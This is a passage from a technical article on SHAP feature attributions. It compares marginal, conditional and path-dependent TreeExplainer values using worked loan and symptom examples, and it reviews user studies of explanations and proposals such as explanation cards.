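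The proof assumes that the outcome doesn't influence the features, so it doesn't apply to many medical tests. In the glucose example, the method would discard breakfast, which predicts nothing on its own but is useful once the glucose level is known.

### More than two questions

Even for prediction alone, "importance" has several meanings. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, distinguish four and show with a small example that they needn't agree. The outcome is the product of two independent inputs, Z and W, plus noise. A third variable, Q, has no role in the product but is correlated with Z. With a correlation of 0.8 and all three variables standardised, the measures are:

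| Measure of importance | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the best prediction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Variance explained on its own | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance explained beyond the other two | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of variance explained | 0.287 | 0.607 | 0.107 |

No variable predicts anything alone, because the effect of Z can go either way depending on W. Q gets some Shapley credit because it helps when W is known and Z isn't. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say that this credit is no mistake, since the Shapley value is meant to share out information that several variables carry. (They call the second and third measures "marginal" and "conditional" importance, but neither is a version of SHAP.)

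They recommend choosing an importance measure according to the decision. Someone looking for a cheap measurement to replace the rest needs to know how useful each variable is on its own, while someone deciding whether to collect one more measurement needs to know what it would add to the others. Shapley values are useful for dividing credit among correlated measurements of the same thing.

Their simulations also show how much the type of model matters. They generated data for which they could calculate the true importances and tested how well six kinds of model recovered them, including elastic nets, boosted trees and pretrained networks such as TabPFN. For Shapley importance, they used ten variables and conditional averages from the known distribution. When the outcome consisted only of an interaction, most of the trees and networks identified over 90% of the important variables. The elastic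 net identified 36%, about the same as picking at random. An elastic net can't represent an interaction unless someone adds it as a feature, so the remedy that worked for the simulated leukaemia response would fail here, whichever version of SHAP was then applied.

The slogan also leaves room for disagreement about which version suits which purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends marginal SHAP for debugging and "mechanism discovery", while Chen, Janizek and colleagues recommend conditional SHAP for discovering biological mechanisms. These recommendations are compatible only if the first concerns mechanisms inside the model and the second concerns mechanisms in the world. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly reverses the sides in the debate, listing Aas and colleagues and Frye and colleagues as supporters of the marginal version and Datta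 and colleagues as supporters of the conditional one.

Some users may want both answers. A bank has to tell applicants which entries on the form raised their scores, and it may also want to know which facts about its customers predict default.

Even two sets of numbers may not be enough. Suppose the owner of the meeting room pays for the lamp sensor and wonders whether to keep it. Marginal SHAP gives the lamp all the credit, and conditional SHAP gives it half. But a model retrained without the lamp could use the switch instead and predict just as well, so the sensor's value for this decision is zero.

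## Tree models under SHAP's two software settings

Whether SHAP values are marginal or conditional often depends on the software, and for models built from decision trees it can depend on a setting within one package. TreeExplainer, the SHAP package's tool for these models, has two settings. The "interventional" setting computes marginal SHAP. The developers meant "tree_path_dependent" to estimate conditional SHAP, but it computes something else.

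### What the default selects

According to SHAP's documentation, the default option, "auto", selects the interventional setting if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent setting if not. `TreeExplainer(model, X)` and `TreeExplainer(model)` can therefore return different attributions for the same prediction, even though the user hasn't chosen a setting in either call.

SHAP added "auto" in version 0.47.0, in March 2025. Its *Release notes* (2026) list no change to this default up to version 0.52.0 (28 May 2026), and neither do the notes for the 0.53 release candidate.

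Papers describe the default differently. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, say TreeExplainer uses the path-dependent method unless the user asks for independence. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) says the interventional algorithm runs by default when the user provides a reference data set. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, simply call "interventional" the default.

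The last two descriptions are compatible. In an older version of SHAP's documentation, "interventional" is the default, but "tree_path_dependent" applies when there is no background data. So version 0.47.0 mostly gave a name to what the package already did.

Other software often uses the path-dependent method. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) note in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that XGBoost and LightGBM use it, and it is also the default in shapiq, another package for Shapley values.

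### Following the branches

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, introduced the path-dependent method. To compute v(S), it sends the explained case down the tree from the root. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the case's value. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way. The result is a weighted average of the leaves it reaches:

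v(S) = Σ (value of leaf) × (product of one factor for each split on the way to the leaf)

As *QuadraSHAP* (2026) explains, a known feature's factor is 1 if the case would take that branch and 0 if it wouldn't. An absent feature's factor is the share of training rows that took the branch. For a model with many trees, a feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions from each tree.

The method needs no background data because a trained tree already stores these counts. It is also fast because it tracks what share of the feature sets of each size reaches each leaf, instead of going through all 2^M sets. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of computing time to explain a 333-feature kidney disease model precisely enough.

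They call the results exact, and the Shapley values are exact for this v. But v can be far from the conditional average it is meant to estimate.

### One tree worked by hand

Suppose a lender approves applicants who have both a job and savings. Of all applicants, 45% have both, 45% have neither, 5% have only a job and 5% have only savings. The tree splits on the job first:

- No job (50% of the training rows): output 0
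- Job (50%): split on savings
  - No savings (10% of the rows in this branch): output 0
  - Savings (90%): output 1

The average output is 0.45. For an applicant with both a job and savings, the output is 1, so the attributions have to add up to 0.55.

| Known features | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional | v(S), path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Job | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
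| Savings | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule and the data treat the two features alike, and so do marginal and conditional SHAP, which both give each feature 0.275. The path-dependent method gives

job: ½ (0.90 − 0.45) + ½ (1 − 0.50) = 0.475

savings: ½ (0.50 − 0.45) + ½ (1 − 0.90) = 0.075

This happens because the training counts within a branch reflect only the splits above it. The savings split is below the job split, so its counts come only from applicants with a job. If the job is known and savings are absent, the method uses the 90% from that branch, which is the correct conditional share. The job split is at the top of the tree, so its counts come from all applicants. If savings are known and the job is absent, the method still gives each branch 50%, as marginal SHAP would, although 90% of applicants with savings have a job.

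The 2018 paper describes each leaf's weight as the proportion of training rows that fall into that leaf, among the rows that match the known features. This is true when the tree splits on the known features first, but not in general. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) writes out the probabilities that the algorithm implicitly assumes. The branch weights at an absent feature's split depend on earlier splits along the path, but knowing a feature further down never changes them.

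This tree doesn't store enough information to calculate the marginal v({job}) or the conditional v({savings}). Both depend on how many applicants without a job have savings. The tree doesn't split those applicants by savings, so its counts don't include that number.

### Neither marginal nor conditional

The other three kinds of applicant make the mixture easier to see. Each cell gives the attribution for the job, then for savings.

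| Applicant | Marginal | Conditional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | 0.275, 0.275 | 0.275, 0.275 | 0.475, 0.075 |
| Job only | 0.025, −0.475 | 0.225, −0.675 | 0.225, −0.675 |
| Savings only | −0.475, 0.025 | −0.675, 0.225 | −0.475, 0.025 |
| Neither | −0.225, −0.225 | −0.225, −0.225 | −0.225, −0.225 |

The path-dependent method matches conditional SHAP for applicants who have only a job and marginal SHAP for applicants who have only savings. It matches neither for applicants who have both. It is therefore a third method, and Kumar and colleagues are wrong to class it as conditional.

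SHAP plots often rank features by the average size of their attributions. In this example, the path-dependent averages are 0.35 for the job and 0.17 for savings, so a chart would show the job as about twice as important. The two features have equal averages under marginal SHAP (0.25 each) and conditional SHAP (0.27 each).

A tree that splits on savings first makes the same decisions but would reverse the ranking. Since the two features are interchangeable in the data, they are equally good first splits, and the training software might choose between them by column order. A user reported the same problem in the GitHub discussion *TreeSHAP is not exact*, which began with a single XGBoost tree. Two features received different attributions even though the data and the model were symmetric in them.

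Lundberg and colleagues claim that their method shares credit equally among the features of such "and" rules, whatever each feature's depth in the tree. In their methods section, they add the condition that the features are independent and identically distributed. The claim fails here because the features are correlated. If half the applicants had a job and, independently, half had savings, each feature would get 0.375.

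Liu and colleagues prove that two trees with identical predictions can get different path-dependent attributions, and that these attributions don't necessarily approach the marginal values even with unlimited data.

Filom and colleagues construct a pair of trees that are almost equally good by the usual criteria for choosing splits, so training could plausibly produce either. In one region of the data, which contains 27% of the cases, the attributions work out as follows:

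| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on x₂ first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on x₁ first | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Marginal SHAP, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |

Here the feature that the tree splits on first gets the smaller attribution, unlike job in the lender's tree. The order of the splits affects the attributions in both examples, but the direction of the effect can differ.

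### Evidence from larger models

In the simulation by Aas and colleagues with ten skewed features, Tree SHAP had an average error of 1.181, against 1.182 for Kernel SHAP. So the path-dependent method was no better an estimate of conditional SHAP than a method that ignores the dependence between known and absent features. (The similar errors don't mean that the two gave similar attributions, since two estimates can be equally far from the target in different directions.)

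Frye and colleagues also tried the method on their drug-use forest and found that it favours features that the trees split on early. This bias is hard to notice because tree algorithms usually split on informative features first, so users expect those features to rank highly.

Averaging over a forest of different trees doesn't always remove the bias. If half the trees split on the job first and half on savings, the bias cancels out for the applicant with both a job and savings, and each feature gets 0.275. But for an applicant with only a job, the average is 0.125 for the job and −0.575 for savings, exactly halfway between the marginal and conditional values. More trees would make the result less arbitrary but wouldn't turn it into either version of SHAP.

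The Saabas method, which TreeExplainer runs if the user sets `approximate=True`, is cruder but does better in this forest. It reveals the features in a single order, the one in which the tree splits on them, so the training counts at each step reflect exactly the features already known. For the applicant with only a job, averaging the Saabas values of the two kinds of tree gives 0.225 and −0.675, the same as conditional SHAP.

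Lundberg and colleagues prove a general form of this result for infinitely many random, fully grown trees on binary features. Real forests don't meet these conditions, and for a single tree the Saabas values depend heavily on the order of the splits.

Like marginal SHAP, the path-dependent method gives zero attribution to any feature that no tree uses. A non-zero attribution for such a feature therefore can't come from either of TreeExplainer's two settings.

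### One background row at a time

The interventional setting computes marginal SHAP by averaging single-reference games, each of which compares the case with one background row. Lundberg and colleagues introduced it as "Independent Tree SHAP" to explain quantities such as a model's error. Adding up the trees' attributions doesn't work when a nonlinear function transforms the sum of their outputs, but with a single background row the algorithm can approximate the transformation's effect. The documentation now justifies the setting by citing the causal argument of Janzing and colleagues.

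The algorithm sends the case and the background row down the tree. If both would take the same branch, it follows that branch. If they would separate, it follows both, using the case's branch for sets that include the split feature and the background row's branch for sets that don't. If the tree later splits on that feature again, each path keeps following the same row as before.

Suppose the path to a leaf involves d features on which the two rows separate, and k of them have to take the case's value. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* shows that the path then works like an "and" rule, because only one combination of these d features leads to the leaf. The leaf's contribution is therefore easy to calculate:

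- each of the k features gains (k − 1)! (d − k)! / d! times the leaf's value
- each of the other d − k features loses k! (d − k − 1)! / d! times the leaf's value.

For the lender's approved applicant, only the leaf with output 1 matters. An applicant with neither a job nor savings differs on both features, so d = k = 2 and each feature gains 1/2. The full comparison is:

| Background row | Share of applicants | Job | Savings |
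|---|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 45% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Job only | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| Savings only | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The order of the splits does not affect this result, because the algorithm depends only on the model's output for each combination of values.

### Choosing the background

Since the attributions are averages of such comparisons, changing the background data changes what they measure. Four reasonable choices of background data each give different attributions for the same approved applicant and tree.

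| Background data | Base value | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Refused applicants | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Applicants with a job | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Approved applicants | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the background data consists of applicants who have a job, an employed applicant's job gets an attribution of zero because everyone in the comparison group also has one. The model may still use employment in its predictions.

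For a refused applicant who has a job but no savings, a comparison with all applicants gives SHAP values of 0.025 for the job and −0.475 for savings. A comparison with approved applicants gives 0 and −1, which is probably closer to what the applicant wants to know. A bank that publishes SHAP values should therefore say who is in the background data. The base value alone doesn't identify the group, because different groups can have the same average output.

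The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. Lundberg and colleagues used 200. In the lender example, a random sample of 100 applicants gives each attribution a standard error of about 0.03, so the attributions for the job and savings would usually look slightly unequal. With 1,000 applicants, the standard error falls to about 0.01.

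By default, SHAP keeps at most 100 rows of background data and draws a sample from any larger dataset. In *improve transparency concerning background samples* (CloseChoice, 2024), a user complained that TreeExplainer always cut the data to 100 rows. CloseChoice, one of the package's developers, suggested passing the data as `maskers.Independent(X, max_samples=1000)`, but the user replied that this hadn't worked.

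Since version 0.52.0, the package has logged an `INFO` message when it samples the background data. Python doesn't display `INFO` messages by default, so it is safer to count the rows in the explainer's `data` attribute.

Newer algorithms make large backgrounds more practical. The interventional algorithm's running time grows with the number of explained cases multiplied by the number of background rows. Liu and colleagues process the background once and store the results, so the running time grows with the sum instead.

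Filom and colleagues calculate marginal SHAP for CatBoost without separate background data. CatBoost is a package whose trees use the same split everywhere on a given level. If the lender's tree also split applicants without a job by savings, each of its four leaves would correspond to one combination of job and savings. The number of training applicants in each leaf would then be enough to calculate marginal SHAP over the whole training set.

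### Identifying the version behind a plot

A SHAP plot normally doesn't show which method produced it. For a tree model, these steps usually settle the matter:

1. Find the code that created the explainer. If it sets `feature_perturbation` to "tree_path_dependent", the attributions are path-dependent. If it says "interventional", check that it also supplies background data, because older versions could switch to the path-dependent method without it.
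2. If the code doesn't name a setting, look for background data. In recent versions, the attributions are marginal if the code supplies it and path-dependent if it doesn't. For code from around 2019, check the documentation of the installed version, because the default may have been different.
3. Check whether the attributions came from XGBoost's or LightGBM's own function instead of the SHAP package. If so, they are probably path-dependent.
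4. If only a notebook remains, read its printed output. *SHAP eda.ipynb*, for example, contains the message "Setting feature_perturbation = "tree_path_dependent" because no background data was given."
5. Look at the scale. TreeExplainer can convert XGBoost's log odds to probabilities only in the interventional setting, so XGBoost attributions that add up to a probability point to marginal SHAP. This doesn't work for scikit-learn's random forests, whose ordinary output is already a probability.
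6. If the model and the data are still available, run both settings and compare the results with the plot. Use several cases, since the methods can agree on some of them, as they did for the applicant with neither a job nor savings. An interventional run also needs the original background rows, or at least a similar sample.

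## How people judge SHAP explanations

People can misread a SHAP plot even when they know which version of SHAP produced it. Much of the dispute over SHAP also rests on intuitions, mostly those of researchers, such as the idea that a light switch shouldn't get credit for the output of a model that ignores it. A few studies have tested how other people divide credit for a prediction, and whether SHAP explanations help them make decisions.

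### Fever, cough and three men's winnings

Lundberg and Lee included two such studies in their 2017 paper. They assumed that a good explanation should match the one people give when they understand the model. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compared the participants' answers with explanations from SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT.

In the first task, 30 people learned about a sickness score that is 5 for someone with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for someone with both, and 0 for someone with neither. They then divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the second task, 52 people read about three men who together won $1 for each question the best of them answered correctly. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, and the participants divided the $5 among them.

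The Shapley values are easy to calculate if the baseline is no symptoms and no correct answers. Whichever symptom comes first adds 5 and the other subtracts 3, so each averages 1. The man with five correct answers adds $5 if he comes before the man with four and $1 if he comes after, so he gets $3. The man with four gets $2, and the third gets nothing. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other two methods. They show only the most common answer to each task, so we can't tell how many people gave a different one.

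Neither task involved correlated features. The participants weren't told how often fever and cough occur together, or whether the men tend to get similar scores. An absent feature meant no symptom or no correct answers, so there was no need to choose a distribution for its value. The results are some evidence for averaging over orders, but not for or against the independence assumption.

Lundberg and colleagues ran a similar study in 2018 with 34 people. A decision tree gave a disease risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and almost none to everyone else, and the average risk was 20. Participants divided the 60 points above average between the two symptoms. Most often they split them equally, as SHAP does. Fewer people gave more to fever, which the tree splits on first, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does.

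In this example each leaf of the tree contains the same number of cases, which makes fever and cough independent. Marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP and the path-dependent method all give each symptom 30 points, so the study couldn't distinguish between them.

A correlation between two equally common symptoms wouldn't have helped, because marginal and conditional SHAP would still agree, as they did for the lender's approved applicant. A test requires a case where they disagree. For example, a study could describe the meeting room and ask people to divide the 1/2 between the lamp and the switch. Neither paper included such a task.

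### Effects on decisions

An explanation can match people's intuitions without being useful to them. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP helps people spot a model's false alarms. In the first experiment, 102 students saw census records of people a model had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year and judged whether the model was right.

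The students were correct 61% of the time with SHAP values and 59% without them. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a further test showed that any real difference was probably smaller than five percentage points. They also rated their mental effort about the same, at 4.8 with SHAP values and 4.7 without them on a nine-point scale. The SHAP values came from the 2018 tree algorithm, so the study tested the path-dependent method.

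The second experiment used data on pupils' mathematics results at two Portuguese schools. First, 20 students judged how each fact about a pupil affected the chance of the predicted result. For most pupils, the students' judgements had a rank correlation above 0.20 with the SHAP values. Weerts and colleagues call this strong agreement, although 0.20 is a low threshold. The students were judging what matters for real pupils, so the comparison tests the model as much as the explanation, and a correct explanation of a strange model would score badly.

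Another 57 people then judged the model's predictions with and without SHAP values. Again, the SHAP values made no significant difference to accuracy or mental effort, but they changed what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP values mentioned the number of absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports a large experiment that used a placebo explanation as a control. Feature attributions helped people only slightly, and sometimes led to worse decisions. However, Weerts and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which explanations of this kind helped people predict a model's output. People may learn to predict a model better without learning to recognise its mistakes.

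### Eight versions tested on 37 people

None of these studies compared marginal with conditional SHAP, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) did, in a comparison of eight kinds of Shapley value. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases. Two thirds of the participants already knew about Shapley values.

The cases came from five data sets covering risks in pregnancy, German loans, home equity credit, income and card fraud. Each data set had a logistic regression and a model made of decision trees. Participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high", and the case's original data. They then decided whether the case was a risk, said how confident they were, and rated the explanation "clear" or "confusing". They didn't know which version they were seeing, and some cases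 had no explanation.

The table shows the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The clarity ratios compare each version with the average explanation, and the others compare it with no explanation. For example, if people rated half of all explanations clear, a clarity ratio of 1.52 for one version would mean that they rated 60% of its explanations clear.

| Source of absent values | Clarity | Confidence | Correct decision |
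|---|---|---|---|
| All set to zero | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| All set to their means | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform over possible values | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Joint marginal distribution (marginal SHAP) | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Product of marginals | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional distribution (conditional SHAP) | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Altered cases with a different prediction | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
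| Real cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Participants rated the version of SHAP that uses the product of marginals as the clearest. The paper calls this version "joint-marginal", as Merrick and Taly do. It creates even more unrealistic inputs than marginal SHAP does.

The paper suggests that explanations that are "true to the model" may be easier to understand. But marginal SHAP is also true to the model in this sense, and it scored slightly lower for clarity than conditional SHAP. The product of marginals' lead is also uncertain. That method scored significantly higher for clarity than the average explanation, but only about 1.5 standard errors higher than marginal SHAP, if we treat the two estimates as independent.

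No version significantly improved decisions, but the standard errors are large, so a moderate effect is still possible. For conditional SHAP, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.4. The median decision took between 0% and 16% longer with an explanation than without one.

Conditional SHAP raised confidence the most but did not make decisions more accurate. The paper warns that this could encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. It recommends the marginal, product-of-marginals and conditional versions for clarity, but advises caution with the conditional one because of its effect on confidence.

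The result for conditional SHAP may partly reflect how the study calculated it. The study used neural networks to estimate all the attributions so that it could produce explanations quickly. For conditional SHAP, the network's top feature matched that of a more precise calculation only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for marginal SHAP. Participants therefore often saw a poor estimate of conditional SHAP, but they were still more confident.

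Common automatic tests of explanations didn't predict what people thought of them. One test removes features in order of their attributions and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Setting absent features to zero did best on this test but had the lowest clarity score. Marginal SHAP and the product of marginals had different clarity scores, but their average scores matched each other on this test and also on the reverse test, which adds features back.

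The clarity ratings are also weak evidence about intuition, because someone can find a bar chart clear and still misread it. Participants weren't asked which feature had driven a prediction or what they thought an attribution meant.

### One applicant and three questions

A person who asks why a bank refused a loan may want to know which inputs the model used, which facts about the applicant were informative, or what change would lead to approval. Chen, Janizek and colleagues separate the first two questions by distinguishing explanations that are "true to the model" from those that are "true to the data". The third question differs from both.

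A bank's model uses income and savings, both standardised, and approves anyone with a score of at least 0:

score = income + 2 × savings

Income averages $50,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, and savings average $20,000 with a standard deviation of $8,000. The two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. The applicant earns $40,000 and has savings of $20,000, which are −1 and 0 in standardised form. The score is therefore −1, and the bank refuses the loan.

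| | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal SHAP | −1 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | −1.8 | +0.8 |
| Increase needed for approval if the other stays the same | $10,000 | $4,000 |

The model uses both income and savings, and a change of one standard deviation in savings affects the score twice as much as the same change in income. Yet marginal SHAP gives savings an attribution of zero, because the applicant's savings are exactly average. The zero is correct as a comparison with the average applicant, but it would mislead someone who took it to mean that the model ignores savings.

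Income is more informative than savings here. People who earn $40,000 have an average score of −2.6, because they usually have little in savings as well. People with $20,000 in savings average 0, the same as the overall population. Conditional SHAP gives savings a positive value because this applicant has saved more than most people on that income.

To get the loan, the applicant needs either another $10,000 of income or another $4,000 of savings. The change in savings is smaller, but marginal SHAP gives savings an attribution of zero and conditional SHAP gives it a positive one. An applicant who looked only at the negative attributions would try to earn more.

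Chen, Janizek and colleagues call independent features the best case for feature attribution. If income and savings were independent, both versions would give income −1 and savings 0. But neither would show that an extra $4,000 of savings would still be enough for approval.

The figures in the last row of the table also assume that income and savings can change separately. Suppose instead that the whole correlation exists because people with higher incomes save more. A lasting raise of about $3,850 would then eventually add about $2,460 to savings, and the two increases together would be enough. As with the loan instalments, this calculation requires causal knowledge.

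Kumar and colleagues give an even simpler example of an attribution that suggests the wrong action. Their model has only one input, so the problem can't come from correlated features. The input x is standard normal, and the model outputs 2 − (x − 1)², which averages 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the attribution is +2. Since 1 is above average and the attribution is positive, the person might think that a higher x would give a higher output. But 2 is the highest possible output, so any change in x would lower it.

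They also argue that people who ask for an explanation may not have the average output in mind as the comparison. A refused applicant, for instance, may prefer a comparison with approved applicants. Participants in the 2026 study often found comparisons with a selected range of outputs confusing, but they were reviewing cases rather than asking about their own applications.

Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists using the SHAP package misunderstood what it showed, yet used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In another study that Kumar and colleagues cite, project managers decided that a model was useful because some of its most important features matched their expectations. Plausible attributions may therefore persuade people even if they don't know what the numbers mean.

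### Explanation cards

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever provides an explanation should also state which conclusions it supports. The provider can check these conclusions on the model, but the recipient usually can't.

In their SHAP example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, age has a SHAP value of −0.22. The doctor might assume that age has a similar value for similar patients of about that age. If age has higher SHAP values for older patients, the doctor might also assume that this patient's predicted risk would rise with age.

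Either assumption can be wrong. In one of the paper's models, some patients have positive SHAP values for age while others of nearly the same age have negative ones. In another, the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, but one patient's predicted risk falls when only the age is increased. This can happen if the model contains interactions, because changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features.

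The proposed card plots the SHAP values of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours. It also shows how much the prediction changes when only age varies, with one line for the largest change among these patients and one for the smallest. The doctor can read the plot as the effect of age on the prediction if the two lines are close together, but the card carries a warning against this reading if they are far apart.

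In the loan example, a card would show that the bank's model uses savings, even though this applicant's SHAP value for savings is zero. The model is additive, so the two lines would coincide. The plot for savings would be a straight line that passes through zero at $20,000 and rises by 2 for every additional $8,000.

The card uses marginal SHAP and varies one feature while holding the others fixed, so it can still involve unrealistic combinations of values. The sample card doesn't list the correlated features, and adding them would be useful.

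Günther and colleagues also designed a card for loan applicants that starts with a change that would lead to approval. The card's advice is to build up savings of 100 Deutsche Marks, which works only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The card also includes a warning that a change of job could alter the decision. This answers the applicant's third question more directly than SHAP can.

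They suggest that such cards could help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. For many of these systems, the requirement applies from December 2027.

### A statement to accompany SHAP values

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a reporting checklist, intended mainly for research papers. Its ten items are:

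1. the model and the output being explained
2. what counts as a feature
3. the baseline or background data
4. the value function
5. how the method samples sets of features
6. which mathematical properties the method has
7. the approximation error
8. whether the attributions change when the model or its training data are randomised
9. a measure of accuracy or stability
10. known problems that may apply

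The paper fills in the checklist for a credit risk model, listing the interventional value function, 1,000 background rows and a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. These details identify the version of SHAP, but two of the entries are doubtful. The claim that there is no sampling error is true only for those 1,000 rows. The paper also claims that marginal SHAP gives the two correlated features too little credit together, which isn't true in general, since both versions gave the same total for the car's power and weight.

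Most readers of a SHAP result don't need all ten items. For the refused applicant, the bank could write:

> The model gave this application a score of −1. The average score is 0, and the bank approves applications that score at least 0. Compared with the average, the applicant's income of $40,000 contributed −1 and the savings of $20,000 contributed 0. These are marginal SHAP values. When the calculation treated a value as unknown, it used values from the background data, which are all 20,000 applications the bank received in 2025, whether or not those values were typical for someone with this applicant's income or savings. Income and savings have a correlation of 0.8, so some of the resulting combinations are rare, but they don't distort the result because the model adds up the effects of income and savings. Conditional SHAP values, which take the correlation into account, would be −1.8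 for income and +0.8 for savings. Savings contributed 0 because the applicant's savings are average. The model still uses them, and with the same income, savings of $24,000 would have been enough for approval.

The bank has to run the model with different values to get the information in the final sentence, because SHAP doesn't provide it. If the model had interactions, the bank should also check the model's outputs for the rare combinations before calling them harmless. If the bank reported conditional values as its main result, it would need to explain how it estimated the conditional distribution.

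Günther and colleagues leave user studies of their cards to future work. Such studies should collect more than ratings of clarity. For example, they could ask people what would happen to the applicant's score if savings rose by $4,000, and compare the answers of people who saw only the SHAP values with those of people who also saw a card.
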